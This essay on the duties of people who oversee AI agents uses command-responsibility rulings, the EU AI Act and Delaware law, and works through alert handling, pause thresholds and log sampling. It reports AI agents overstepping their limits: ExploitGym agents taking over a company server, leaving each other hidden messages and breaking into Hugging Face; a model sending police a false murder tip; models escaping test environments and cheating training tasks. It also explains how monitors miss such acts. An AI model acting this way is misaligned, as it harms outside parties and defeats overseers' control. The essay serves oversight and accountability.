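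Three of the five appeal judges at the International Criminal Court found that assessment unreasonable. The majority held that a commander need not use "every single conceivable measure within his or her arsenal". Commanders may weigh costs and benefits, and may choose the least disruptive measure if they can reasonably expect it to work. The majority saw "a very real risk" of judging them with hindsight. Comparing the crimes with a list of things the commander could have done is not enough to prove that he failed in his duty. The court must identify the concrete step that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken in those circumstances, and the accused does not have to prove that his own steps were sufficient.

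The majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of a remote commander whose troops were in a foreign country. It also objected that they had blamed Bemba for the flaws in his inquiries without asking whether:

1. the flaws were serious enough;
2. he knew about them;
3. anyone could have corrected them;
4. he had the authority to do so.

Whether measures were adequate also depended on the number of crimes, since measures that could not contain 500 might have been enough for the 20 or so that a prosecutor proved.

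Judges Monageng and Hofmański would have upheld Bemba's conviction (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sanji Mmasenono Monageng and Judge Piotr Hofmański*, 2018). They accepted that some of the majority's general statements might be correct, but saw little difference between asking what a commander should have done and what he could have done, since both questions concern steps that nobody took. In their view, the trial judges had named concrete measures Bemba could have taken and had considered his distance from his troops. He had created commissions and missions, two of which operated inside the Central African Republic at the height of the conflict. The dissenting judges thought the inclusion of local people in an inquiry showed that he could overcome the practical difficulties.

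They disagreed most sharply about flawed inquiries. Monageng and Hofmański thought it did not matter who caused the flaws. In their view, if a measure produces unsatisfactory results and the commander has others available, he has not done his duty until he follows up.

The majority has many critics. A contributor to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* writes that it "placed the bar quite low" for commanders. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* warns that distinctions based on location could let remote commanders shirk their duties.

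For overseers of AI agents, the majority offers better guidance on hindsight, and the dissenters on follow-up. A reviewer should have to name a specific step, such as withdrawing the password by Thursday evening, and explain why a competent lead would have taken it, instead of listing twelve precautions that look sensible after the loss. A lead who asks for the password to be withdrawn but never checks that it was has a weaker excuse than Bemba did, because checking takes an engineer a few minutes, whereas Bemba would have had to send investigators back into a war zone.

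Physical distance hardly matters, since a lead on another continent can still withdraw a password. The closer parallel to Bemba's difficulty is an agent on another company's servers, where the overseer may need that company's help to get the logs. Even then, an overseer who asks for help must still use their own powers. When the judges confirmed the charges against Bemba in 2009, they were unimpressed by his letter requesting an international investigation, which he sent more than two months into the operation, when he could have started an inquiry himself. An overseer who opens a support ticket with the vendor and leaves the agent running makes a similar choice.

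### From the alert to a closed ticket

The five steps proposed here for responding to an agent alert are adapted from the tribunals' measures. Their order is flexible, but if the agent could repeat the act within minutes, the overseer should first decide whether to pause it.

Before changing anything, the overseer saves a copy of the transcript, the system logs and the agent's current permissions somewhere the agent cannot write to. This usually takes a few minutes. Restarting the agent first may erase its working files, and a routine retention rule may delete the transcript later.

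The overseer should narrow the question to one that can be answered quickly. In half an hour, an engineer can probably establish how the agent got the password and whether it can use it again tonight, but nobody can establish in that time whether the agent is safe. The wrong narrow question is more dangerous than a broad one. A lead who asked only whether the clinic's agent had destroyed any customer data would have learned that the files were a test copy, and might have closed the ticket.

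**Decide whether to pause while inquiring.** The overseer needs to make this decision explicitly, because an agent keeps running if nobody decides anything.

An overseer on notice should escalate to a named person with the power to act, saying what the overseer wants and by when. If that person doesn't reply, the overseer should try someone else.

An overseer who closes an alert must write down a reason that a colleague can check, such as "Password withdrawn at 10:40, and the agent's next login as administrator failed." Writing only "false positive" records the conclusion without the reason for it.

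In 2026, Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of its automated monitors' flags as false positives. The monitors had flagged defects in tasks used to train its models, such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Because of the dismissals, some flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

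| Step | How it fails | What the failure leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | Someone restarts the agent or lets the log expire | A gap in the record, with a restart or deletion time next to it |
| Narrow | The inquiry covers the damage but not the cause | Notes that never mention the password |
| Pause | Nobody makes a decision | Further runs after the alert, with no entry explaining them |
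| Escalate | The message goes to someone absent or powerless | A sent message with no reply and no second attempt |
| Close | The overseer dismisses the alert to clear the queue | A one-word reason, or dozens of tickets closed in the same minute |

These traces help a reviewer distinguish an overseer who inquired but reached the wrong conclusion from one who never inquired. They are not conclusive, because people at small companies settle things by talking, so a missing note is weaker evidence there than at a company whose staff document everything.

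### When to pause

An overseer should pause an agent when the expected harm that a pause would prevent is greater than the loss it would cause. If *p* is the probability that a pause would prevent the harm, *H* the size of the harm and *C* the loss from pausing, the overseer should pause when *p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* ÷ *H*.

If a pause costs $20,000 and the harm would cost $5 million, the threshold for pausing is a 0.4% chance of harm, or 1 in 250. An overseer who is 99% sure that the alert is harmless should still pause. Few people would conclude this by intuition, but it makes "I thought it was probably nothing" a poor defence when a pause costs far less than the harm. In the clinic case, delaying the removal of duplicates by one night might cost €100 and losing the records €200,000, so the threshold is 1 in 2,000.

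The formula shows roughly how sure an overseer needs to be before letting an agent continue. It can't settle close calls, because nobody can tell a 0.3% risk from a 0.5% risk by reading an alert. It favours narrow measures because those that cost less are justified at a lower risk. If withdrawing one permission costs $500 instead of $20,000, the threshold falls to 1 in 10,000. The *Bemba* majority's "least disruptive measure" is often the best choice here, as long as it removes the danger.

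The rule can produce absurd results if applied mechanically. In the earlier example, a monitor raised about 1,009 alerts a day, each with a 0.9% chance of being correct. That is above the 0.4% threshold, so the company would pause for every alert, at a cost of about $20 million a day. Pausing would still be better than ignoring the alerts if each of the 9 harmful runs did $5 million of damage. But reading all the alerts would take 84 hours, which costs $8,400 at $100 an hour. The overseer should therefore take a quick look at an alert before pausing, unless the harm could happen during the look.

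Constant stopping causes harms that a per-pause estimate of harm leaves out. People whose work keeps halting will press for a less sensitive monitor, or restart the agent without reading why it stopped. A pause can also be dangerous in itself, for example if the agent is allocating hospital beds, and that danger should be counted in *C*.

Some harms cannot sensibly be traded off against other goals. The *Bemba* majority allowed commanders to weigh how their measures would affect military operations. But trial judges at the Rwanda tribunal had earlier held, in the case of Augustin Bizimungu, the army's chief of staff, that commanders may not simply rank military or other aims above keeping civilians alive.

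A company can list in advance the harms it will not trade against delay, such as deaths or the exposure of medical histories, and pause whenever an alert gives notice of one of them. Treating such harms as infinitely bad would not work, because any probability above zero would then require a pause and the agent could never run. Whether the harm is reversible also matters, because the supplier can run a postponed clean-up tomorrow but cannot reconstruct a diabetic dog's dosing history if no record of it remains.

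### The 30-minute rule and the blocking classifier

OpenAI and Anthropic published new practices in August 2026, after their models had gained access to outside systems during security tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes automated alerts that page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false positive.

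This changes what a reviewer has to prove. Ordinarily, the reviewer must show that an alert was alarming enough to call for action and that a competent person would have acted. Under OpenAI's rule, if the page went out at 2:00 and by 2:30 there is neither a pause nor a finding of a false positive, the responder has not met the expectation, whatever they thought of the alert. The reviewer can therefore use two timestamps to prove that a lack of response, which would otherwise be ambiguous, was a breach.

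Failing to answer a page breaches a company's rule, but it does not prove that the responder knew what the agent was doing. A responder who slept through the page failed to do the job but learned nothing about the agent. If the pager was broken, the responder did not fail to do the job.

The rule has weak points. It covers only alerts that the system rates as most severe. A tired responder may be tempted to declare a false positive at minute 29, and Anthropic's experience with dismissed flags suggests that this is a real risk. The word "establish" offers some protection because it requires positive evidence that the alert was wrong, not just a failure to find anything alarming. Thirty minutes is also long enough that an agent could repeat the nine-second PocketOS deletion 200 times.

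Anthropic's classifier for escapes from test environments avoids that delay by blocking the action and ending the task without waiting for a human. If the human it alerts does nothing, the task stays stopped. The overseer's main duty is then to find out what happened before allowing a restart, and a reviewer would naturally ask who restarted the task and why.

Automatic blocking has drawbacks too, because it stops only what the classifier recognises and ends some harmless tasks. Ending a harmless task is tolerable in a test, which the company can run again, but worse when an agent is halfway through a payroll. The two companies' approaches may converge, because OpenAI says it is working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. OpenAI has also written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

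A reviewer should not hold a small software supplier with one on-call engineer to a 30-minute deadline that it never adopted. But the clinic's supplier could have automatically blocked deletions outside the assigned folder at little cost, and the clinic would then have lost no files even if the lead had slept through every alert.

Long pauses are possible even when they are expensive. Anthropic stopped its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training and still had its largest planned run on hold in late August. It says this caused significant cost and delay. These examples are reason for some scepticism when an executive claims that a business could never afford to stop an agent for an afternoon.

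### When the reporting clock starts

Some laws also require companies, though not individual overseers, to report serious AI incidents to the authorities. The reporting deadline may start when an overseer learns of the incident.

New York's RAISE Act applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

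California's SB 53 also covers frontier developers and, in the text Counsel Stack reproduces, gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. ZwillGen, a law firm, describes such incidents as model behaviour that causes or materially risks harms including death and serious injury. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

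Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider must report no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. Shorter limits apply to deaths and some other grave cases.

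| Law | What starts the clock | Main deadline | Does it apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, New York | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| SB 53, California | Discovery of the incident | 15 days | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| Article 73, EU AI Act | Awareness of the incident, with an earlier duty once a causal link is reasonably likely | 15 days at most | Probably not in practice |

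FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) explains that this summer's amendments kept the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026, except for provisions with their own dates. But the postponed rules for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 at the earliest, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until then, it is hard to see which systems Article 73 would cover.

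New York's "reasonable belief" trigger resembles the tribunals' "reason to know". The 72-hour reporting period starts once the company has sufficient facts, so the company cannot extend the deadline by delaying its conclusion. Suppose engineers at a frontier developer read transcripts at 10:00 on Monday that plainly show a critical incident, and the company's lawyers agree at 10:00 on Thursday that it was one. The report is due at 10:00 on Thursday. It would be due on Sunday if the period ran only from the lawyers' determination.

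The New York trigger is still narrower than constructive knowledge, because the developer must have learned the facts. A transcript that nobody has opened may not start the time limit. The statute also leaves unclear whose knowledge counts. If courts followed ordinary agency law, an engineer's knowledge might count as the company's before any manager had heard of the problem.

California's word "discovering" leaves more room for argument, since a company could say it had seen strange transcripts but not yet discovered an incident. New York uses similar language for its 24-hour deadline, so its most urgent duty depends on whether the developer has recognised the danger.

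None of these laws would have required the clinic's supplier to report the test deletion. The supplier isn't a frontier developer, and an agent that tidies appointment records is unlikely to count as high-risk. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that rules based on the computing power used for training cannot account for agents, whose risks depend on their autonomy, tools and where people use them. They want reporting duties along the whole deployment supply chain.

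Where a reporting duty applies, meeting the deadline does not satisfy the duty to stop the agent. A developer that lets the agent run until it reports at hour 71 meets New York's deadline but may still fail to prevent the next incident. Repairs can also conflict with the duty to report. Under the 2024 text of Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. Pausing the agent and copying its records usually complies with this rule, but retraining the model or rewriting its instructions may not.

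## What must be monitored before any alert arrives

In one version of the clinic case, the software supplier keeps no logs, so the team lead never receives anything to pause, preserve or escalate. The Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals refused to punish superiors merely for failing to seek knowledge. Any standing duty on someone at the supplier to monitor before a warning arrives must therefore come from another source.

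The most ordinary source of a duty to monitor is a job description. If the supplier's rules had required the lead to review the agent's deletions every Monday, an inquiry could fault the lead for skipping a Monday without relying on international law. Where a company never wrote such a rule, a reviewer can look to legislation and company law. The European Union's AI Act and Delaware company law both contain duties to monitor, though neither was written with a team lead in mind.

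### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's logging and oversight duties apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the compliance site Agent Liability EU, Article 12 bars the provider, usually the company that develops the system, from selling a high-risk system in the EU unless the system records events automatically. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

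Article 14 concerns design. Bauer summarizes it as requiring that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. He stresses that having a person present does not satisfy the article if that person cannot override anything. He adds that regulators can observe only procedure, such as whether someone was trained, which is a poor guide to whether that person could step in.

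The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system's operation according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs they control for at least six months. A deployer with "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may create a serious enough risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

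That phrase resembles the tribunals' "reason to know", but here it accompanies a duty to monitor. A deployer that reads nothing has already breached that duty, so it gains much less from ignorance than a commander would under the *Čelebići* ruling.

The monitoring duty is vague, however. It depends on the provider's instructions, so checking monthly may be enough if the manual recommends it. The duty to keep logs does not require anyone to read them. Both retention rules cover only logs that the company controls, so a deployer whose agent runs on another company's servers may have little to keep.

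Article 26 places these duties on the deploying organisation, so a team lead assigned to oversight does not become liable under the article by accepting the job. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It would look instead for a named reviewer, that person's authority, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The clinic's supplier had none of these for its channel of eleven people.

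### Which agents the Act covers

For the main class of high-risk systems, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 instead of the original date of 2 August 2026, the National Law Review reports. This class covers systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A reviewer in December 2026 can cite the articles as a description of careful practice, but not as rules that a deployer has broken.

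Many agents will remain outside them even then. Nannini and colleagues classify agents by what they do. Agents that screen job applications or assess creditworthiness are high-risk. Coding agents generally are not. Customer service agents usually aren't either, but they become high-risk if a company builds them into credit or insurance decisions. Under this scheme, the clinic's agent is not high-risk, and the agent that wiped PocketOS's database almost certainly isn't either.

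Bauer reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human does not take a system out of the class if that person cannot actually overturn the output. Nannini and colleagues found no guidance on agents from the EU's AI Office as of early 2026.

The classification depends on the area of life a system affects, but an agent's permissions determine whether it can destroy a database. A maintenance agent with an administrator's password may therefore be subject to none of the duties that apply in full to a recruitment agent that can only rank CVs.

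### Following an agent as it works

The oversight during use that Article 14 requires works well for software that scores a loan application for a clerk to act on, but badly for an agent that takes 200 steps overnight. Someone would have to follow the agent in real time to override a step before it took effect. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the Act's oversight rules as ill-suited to systems intended to run largely without people. They attribute the problem to an older view of AI, in which a system's output always takes effect through a human user.

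Nannini and colleagues go further and conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. If they are right, the overseer's diligence could not make such an agent lawful, and the fault would lie with whoever put it into service.

Article 14 can be defended because it imposes a duty about design and does not require someone to watch every step. A provider could make an agent wait for approval before the few actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a backup. People would check the other steps afterwards from the logs. But this defence works only if someone reads the logs, and Article 14 does not specify how many of them must be read.

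### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts impose a duty of oversight on the people who run them. Directors owe this duty to the company, and shareholders usually enforce it by suing on the company's behalf.

The duty takes its name from *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million to settle claims, including claims that it had unlawfully paid doctors who referred patients. Its shareholders argued that the directors should have noticed. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an adequate system for reporting such problems to them. He also called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

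In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court set out two ways directors can breach their duty of oversight. They may fail to set up any reporting system, or they may set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, typically by ignoring red flags. Both require bad faith, which means the directors must have known they were not doing their job, and even gross carelessness is not enough.

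The no-system branch is company law's closest equivalent to a standing monitoring duty, because a plaintiff need not show that any warning reached the board. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let such a claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, whose ice cream was linked to a listeria outbreak in which three people died in 2015. According to the complaint, the board had no food-safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety, although tests had found listeria in the company's factories. The court held that food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream. Blue Bell pointed out that it was subject to food-safety regulation, but the judges replied that following those rules did not show that the board itself was monitoring anything. By the same reasoning, keeping every log the AI Act requires does not show that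 a company's directors would hear about a dangerous agent.

*In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) extended the duty to officers, the senior executives who run a company day to day. Shareholders alleged that McDonald's global head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The trial judge held that officers must gather information about their own area and report red flags upwards. They may also have to report a sufficiently prominent red flag outside it. Officers, like directors, breach the duty only if they act in bad faith.

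This threshold protects almost any board that sets up a mediocre reporting system and believes it is adequate. It resembles Rosen's view that blame must trace back to someone knowingly doing wrong. An executive at the clinic's supplier who never thought about logs would escape blame, while one who wrote "we have no idea what these agents do at night, and I'd rather keep it that way" might not.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that directors must maintain systems that report material risks to the board, and that harm from agents which staff use without approval therefore falls within what a director ought to know. It cites the Delaware cases *Caremark* and *Marchand*, but also Australian and British statutes that require directors to take reasonable care. The Delaware cases alone would not make a director liable for failing to know something they ought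 to have known. The paper also describes a case that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company developed and tested highly capable models without the monitoring needed to protect the public. A ruling could help clarify what a developer owes to people who are not its shareholders.

A team lead is not an officer, so Delaware law applies to the clinic's lead only by analogy. The McDonald's ruling is still a sensible basis for dividing the work. The lead would gather information about the agents they supervise and report anything serious, and the executives would make sure someone was assigned to receive those reports.

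### How many runs someone has to read

Neither the AI Act nor the Delaware cases specify how many runs a reviewer should read, but a reviewer can calculate a number. Suppose a share *p* of an agent's runs are bad, and the reviewer reads *n* runs chosen at random from a very large number. The chance that none is bad is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one bad run is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, *n* must be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*). If 1 run in 1,000 is bad, *n* is about 3,000.

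Readers also miss some of the bad runs they read. If they recognise a fraction *r* of them, *p* becomes *p* × *r*. With 70% recognition, the 3,000 runs become about 4,280. The hours below assume five minutes per run.

| Share of runs that are bad | Runs to read if readers recognise every bad run | Runs to read if they recognise 70% | Reading time at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 430 | 36 hours |
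| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,280 | 357 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 42,800 | 3,567 hours |

Seventy per cent may be too high, since the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed the hidden fault only 39% of the time. At that rate, the middle row would require about 7,600 runs. A company can measure its own rate by planting a few known bad runs in the sample and counting how many its readers catch.

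Having two people read every sampled run takes more readings than having one person read a larger sample. If each independently recognises 70% of bad runs, together they recognise 91%, and the sample needed falls from 4,280 runs to about 3,290. But because each run is read twice, the total rises from 4,280 readings to about 6,580.

A reader who checks 4,280 runs and finds no bad ones has good evidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are bad. At a company whose agents complete 100,000 runs a day, there could still be nearly 100 bad runs every day. The sample must also be random, because someone who reads only the runs that finish during office hours will learn nothing about an agent that works at night.

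Random sampling is a poor way to find a single event. The clinic's supplier had 2,700 runs in nine nights. If only the test deletion was bad, reading 270 randomly chosen runs would have given the lead at most a 10% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the lead would have had to read 2,565 runs, which would have taken 214 hours. An automated search for deletions outside the assigned folder would have been far better. Sampling is useful for finding faults that nobody thought to search for and for checking what a monitor misses.

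### How many agents one person can oversee

The required sample barely grows with the number of runs once that number is large. A sample of 4,280 runs is enough for 100,000 copies of an agent or for a million, provided that they all have the same model, instructions and permissions. Each kind of agent needs its own sample. A company that wants this level of assurance every month needs three readers for each kind, if each can read for 120 hours a month.

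The number of alerts, by contrast, grows with the number of agents. Suppose an overseer has six hours a day for 48 identical agents, each of which completes 20 runs a day and raises an alert every other day. At five minutes each, the alerts take two hours. The other four hours are enough to read 48 runs, or one per agent.

At that pace the overseer needs 89 working days, about four months, to read 4,280 runs. By then the agents will have completed about 85,600 runs, and about 86 of those will be bad if the rate is 1 in 1,000. The overseer has an even chance of recognising a bad run within 21 working days, but a competent person could easily go two months without finding one.

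Three overseers for the same 48 agents would cut the 89 days to about 22, because the alerts would still take two hours in total and all the extra time would go to reading. Whoever sets the number of agents per overseer therefore decides, knowingly or not, how long a fault is likely to go unnoticed. A reviewer should ask that person for the calculation before asking the overseer why the fault took so long to find.

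### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carried them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. At 11:27 p.m. on Saturday 18 July, the model submitted a message there. The model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the page contained no description and that the model left the name and contact fields empty.

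The record was then in Anthropic's test logs and among the police's tips, where it was marked as spam. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it only after Anthropic told them. A complaint from an outsider is one of the strongest signals an overseer can receive, but none came because the police did not know about the tip.

The later dates come mainly from the police account in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

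| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Anthropic knew or could have known |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submitted the tip | The log was available to anyone at the company who searched for it |
| 23 to 30 July | Anthropic reviewed its hacking exercises and disclosed three break-ins | Its models had acted on real systems during tests |
| 9 September | Anthropic reported a fourth break-in, from January, and a much wider search of its transcripts | The wider search had found no other incident as serious as the four break-ins |
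| 28 September | Staff found the tip, and Anthropic shut down the testing process | Actual knowledge |
| 7 October | Anthropic told the police, by their account | |
| 9 October | Anthropic published its report | |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the incident for the first 72 days of that delay, but somebody knew for the last nine, so the two periods deserve different findings.

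The case for treating anyone as having known during the 72 days is weak. The entry was in a stored log, and nothing had pointed to it. The July break-ins showed that Claude could affect real systems during tests, but they involved exercises that were supposed to be offline, and nothing about them suggested false statements to the police. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the wider search covered many tests unrelated to hacking. Even if that search included this transcript, it was looking for break-ins and could easily have missed a form that anyone may fill in.

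The case that someone neglected a standing duty is much stronger. Whoever decided to let an agent act on random live websites needed no alert to see that it might send something to a stranger. The test's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but Anthropic acknowledges that they "did not rule out form submissions". It is debatable whether the model broke any of these rules, so a search for broken rules might have missed the tip. The useful check was to list everything the agent had sent to anyone outside the company.

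That list could have been short. If the test had produced 20,000 runs and 400 of them had submitted a form, one person could have read all 400 in 33 hours. Someone reading runs at random would have had to read 19,000 for a 95% chance of finding the one that sent the tip. Someone who checked the list each working day would have seen the tip on Monday 20 July, ten weeks before Anthropic found it.

Anthropic had actual knowledge of the false tip during the nine days after 28 September. It was right to shut down the test first, since that prevented a repetition. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic reported that it shared the finding on 8 October, "as soon as our technical review was complete". A technical review can establish why the model acted as it did and whether other agencies received something similar. But the police only needed to know that one tip was false, and Anthropic could have phoned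 them on the first day and sent the explanation later.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". That seems true, but largely because a spam filter stopped the tip. The overseers' conduct would have been the same had the tip reached a detective. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

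### Minimum duties

In the table, "law" means a rule that binds someone now or will from the stated date, "analogy" means a rule made for other people that fits overseers reasonably well, and "proposal" covers everything else.

| Duty before any alert | Who bears it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Use agents that record their actions automatically | Organisation | Law for providers of high-risk systems in the EU, mainly from 2 December 2027. Proposal for other agents |
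| Keep those logs for at least six months | Organisation | Law on the same terms, for logs under its control. Proposal for other agents |
| Assign overseers with the competence, training, authority and support to do the job | Organisation | Law for deployers of high-risk systems on the same timetable. Proposal for other agents |
| Monitor the agent in operation, and suspend it when there is reason to think it poses a serious risk | Organisation | Law for deployers of high-risk systems on the same timetable. Proposal for other agents |
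| Make sure that news of serious harm by agents can reach the board | Individual directors | Law in Delaware where the risk is central to the business, but liability requires bad faith |
| Gather information about one's own area and report red flags upwards | Individual | Law for officers of Delaware companies, with the same threshold. Analogy for team leads |
| Read the reports that one's job assigns, or tell someone that nobody is reading them | Individual | Analogy, from the Hostages case |
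| Give every alert channel a named owner and a deputy | Organisation | Proposal |
| Check everything an agent sends to outsiders and every action that nobody can undo | Organisation, which must assign a person | Proposal |
| Read a random sample of the remaining runs, and record what rate of bad runs it could detect | Organisation for the size of the sample, individual for the reading | Proposal |
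| Calculate how many agents each overseer can handle, and repeat the calculation when the number changes | Organisation | Proposal |
| Confirm regularly that logging and alerts still work | Individual overseer | Proposal |

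## A worked case: the signals OpenAI staff saw from May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI staff had been noticing signs of trouble since late May. The case is suitable for testing the whole procedure because on 26 August OpenAI published a blog post and a technical report with dates and times.

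The record is one-sided, however, because a reviewer has to rely mostly on OpenAI for what its staff saw and decided. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) traces nearly everything known about the incident to OpenAI's report, a conference talk by its researchers, a blog post by Hugging Face, and a review by METR and Redwood Research, another outside research group.

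Three groups might have foreseen the danger that agents in these tests would get into other organisations' systems: an internal team that noticed odd behaviour in May, the on-call responders who handled alerts, and the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. OpenAI has not named anyone in these groups, which may overlap.

### What staff saw and decided

In ExploitGym, the test that led to the break-in, each agent gets a piece of software and has to find and exploit a weakness in it. The agents worked in isolated environments, but they could fetch software packages from a shared company server, which had internet access. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

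| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of disallowed internet access | OpenAI has not said |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, which is a search for open entry points on a network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as a message board and as a stepping stone into the network | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
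| 4 to 7 July | The server failed late on 4 July. After an alert on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control | Staff took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face | None |
| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
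| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity involving the server's credentials | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Nothing staff learned after that could have prevented the break-in, so the most important findings concern the 46 days before it.

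All three alerts came on weekends, one of them during the 4 July holiday. An inquiry should find out how many people were on duty.

### The team that noticed in May

The May team had actual knowledge of what it saw. Disallowed internet access indicates a risk of the relevant kind of harm, because an agent that can reach the internet can reach other people's computers. The access was also alarming enough to justify further inquiry, which is all the *Strugar* appeal ruling requires.

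It is less clear whether the information was about these agents. The ExploitGym runs that led to the break-in came weeks later, and the model that did most of the damage was one of several that OpenAI began training in May and June. But the team had seen a weakness in the environment as well as in an agent. Anyone planning to put a more capable agent in the same environment would have wanted to know that agents that were supposed to work alone had found a way to communicate, and that some had got out.

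Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the team responded reasonably, because OpenAI reports what the team observed but not whom it told. Nguyen and colleagues describe the warning signs as "ignored", which goes further than OpenAI's account. A team that sent security a clear report and never heard back would have behaved much better than one that only mentioned the problem in casual conversation. If the team had no power to stop other people's runs, a proper report might have been all it was obliged to do.

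According to the technical report, on 26 May agents in a separate experiment used other people's Hugging Face credentials, which they had found online, to create material on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity is connected to the July break-in, and does not say whether the team saw it. If the team did, the May warning was much stronger, because the team had seen agents misuse accounts at the company that other agents would attack six weeks later.

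### The June alert, in a test that asked for hacking

The responders on 27 June read their alert, investigated it and found the cause, so the number of other alerts cannot explain what went wrong.

The staff's best defence is that hacking was the assigned task, so responders could not have finished the evaluation if they had stopped every run in which an agent behaved like a hacker. A port sweep is alarming on an ordinary office network, but in a hacking test it may only mean that the agents are attempting the task. OpenAI had also deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

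That explains the sweep better than it explains the other things they found. The agents' task in ExploitGym was to attack a particular piece of software. Leaving each other messages and using a company server to move around OpenAI's research network were not part of it. Responders knew the agents had gone beyond their task, or could have worked it out from the test's description. Recognizing the danger to outsiders took another step, but a responder who asked what else the server could connect to would have learned that it could reach the internet.

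So the June responders had reason to inquire, and they did, but they stopped early. On the evening of 26 June, agents had created two administrator accounts on the server. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account that was evidence of the same takeover. Checking the server's list of users on 27 June would probably have revealed the takeover eight days sooner.

Leaving the run going is also hard to justify on cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that stopping it would have cost $50,000 in staff time and wasted computing, and that a break-in at another company would cost $20 million. Stopping would have been worthwhile if the chance of a break-in was above 1 in 400. A company can repeat a test it has stopped, and agents already moving through its network in unplanned ways seem to pose a larger risk than that.

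The responders may have had a good reason that OpenAI has not published. They also may not have made the decision themselves. The report says they "advised" that stopping was not required, which suggests that someone else received the advice and could have rejected it.

### The July repair and the restart

By 5 July the information was alarming however staff interpreted it. Someone had taken over a server that the agents used, and staff evidently suspected the agents, because they revoked the agents' credentials. The leaders of the response become relevant at this point.

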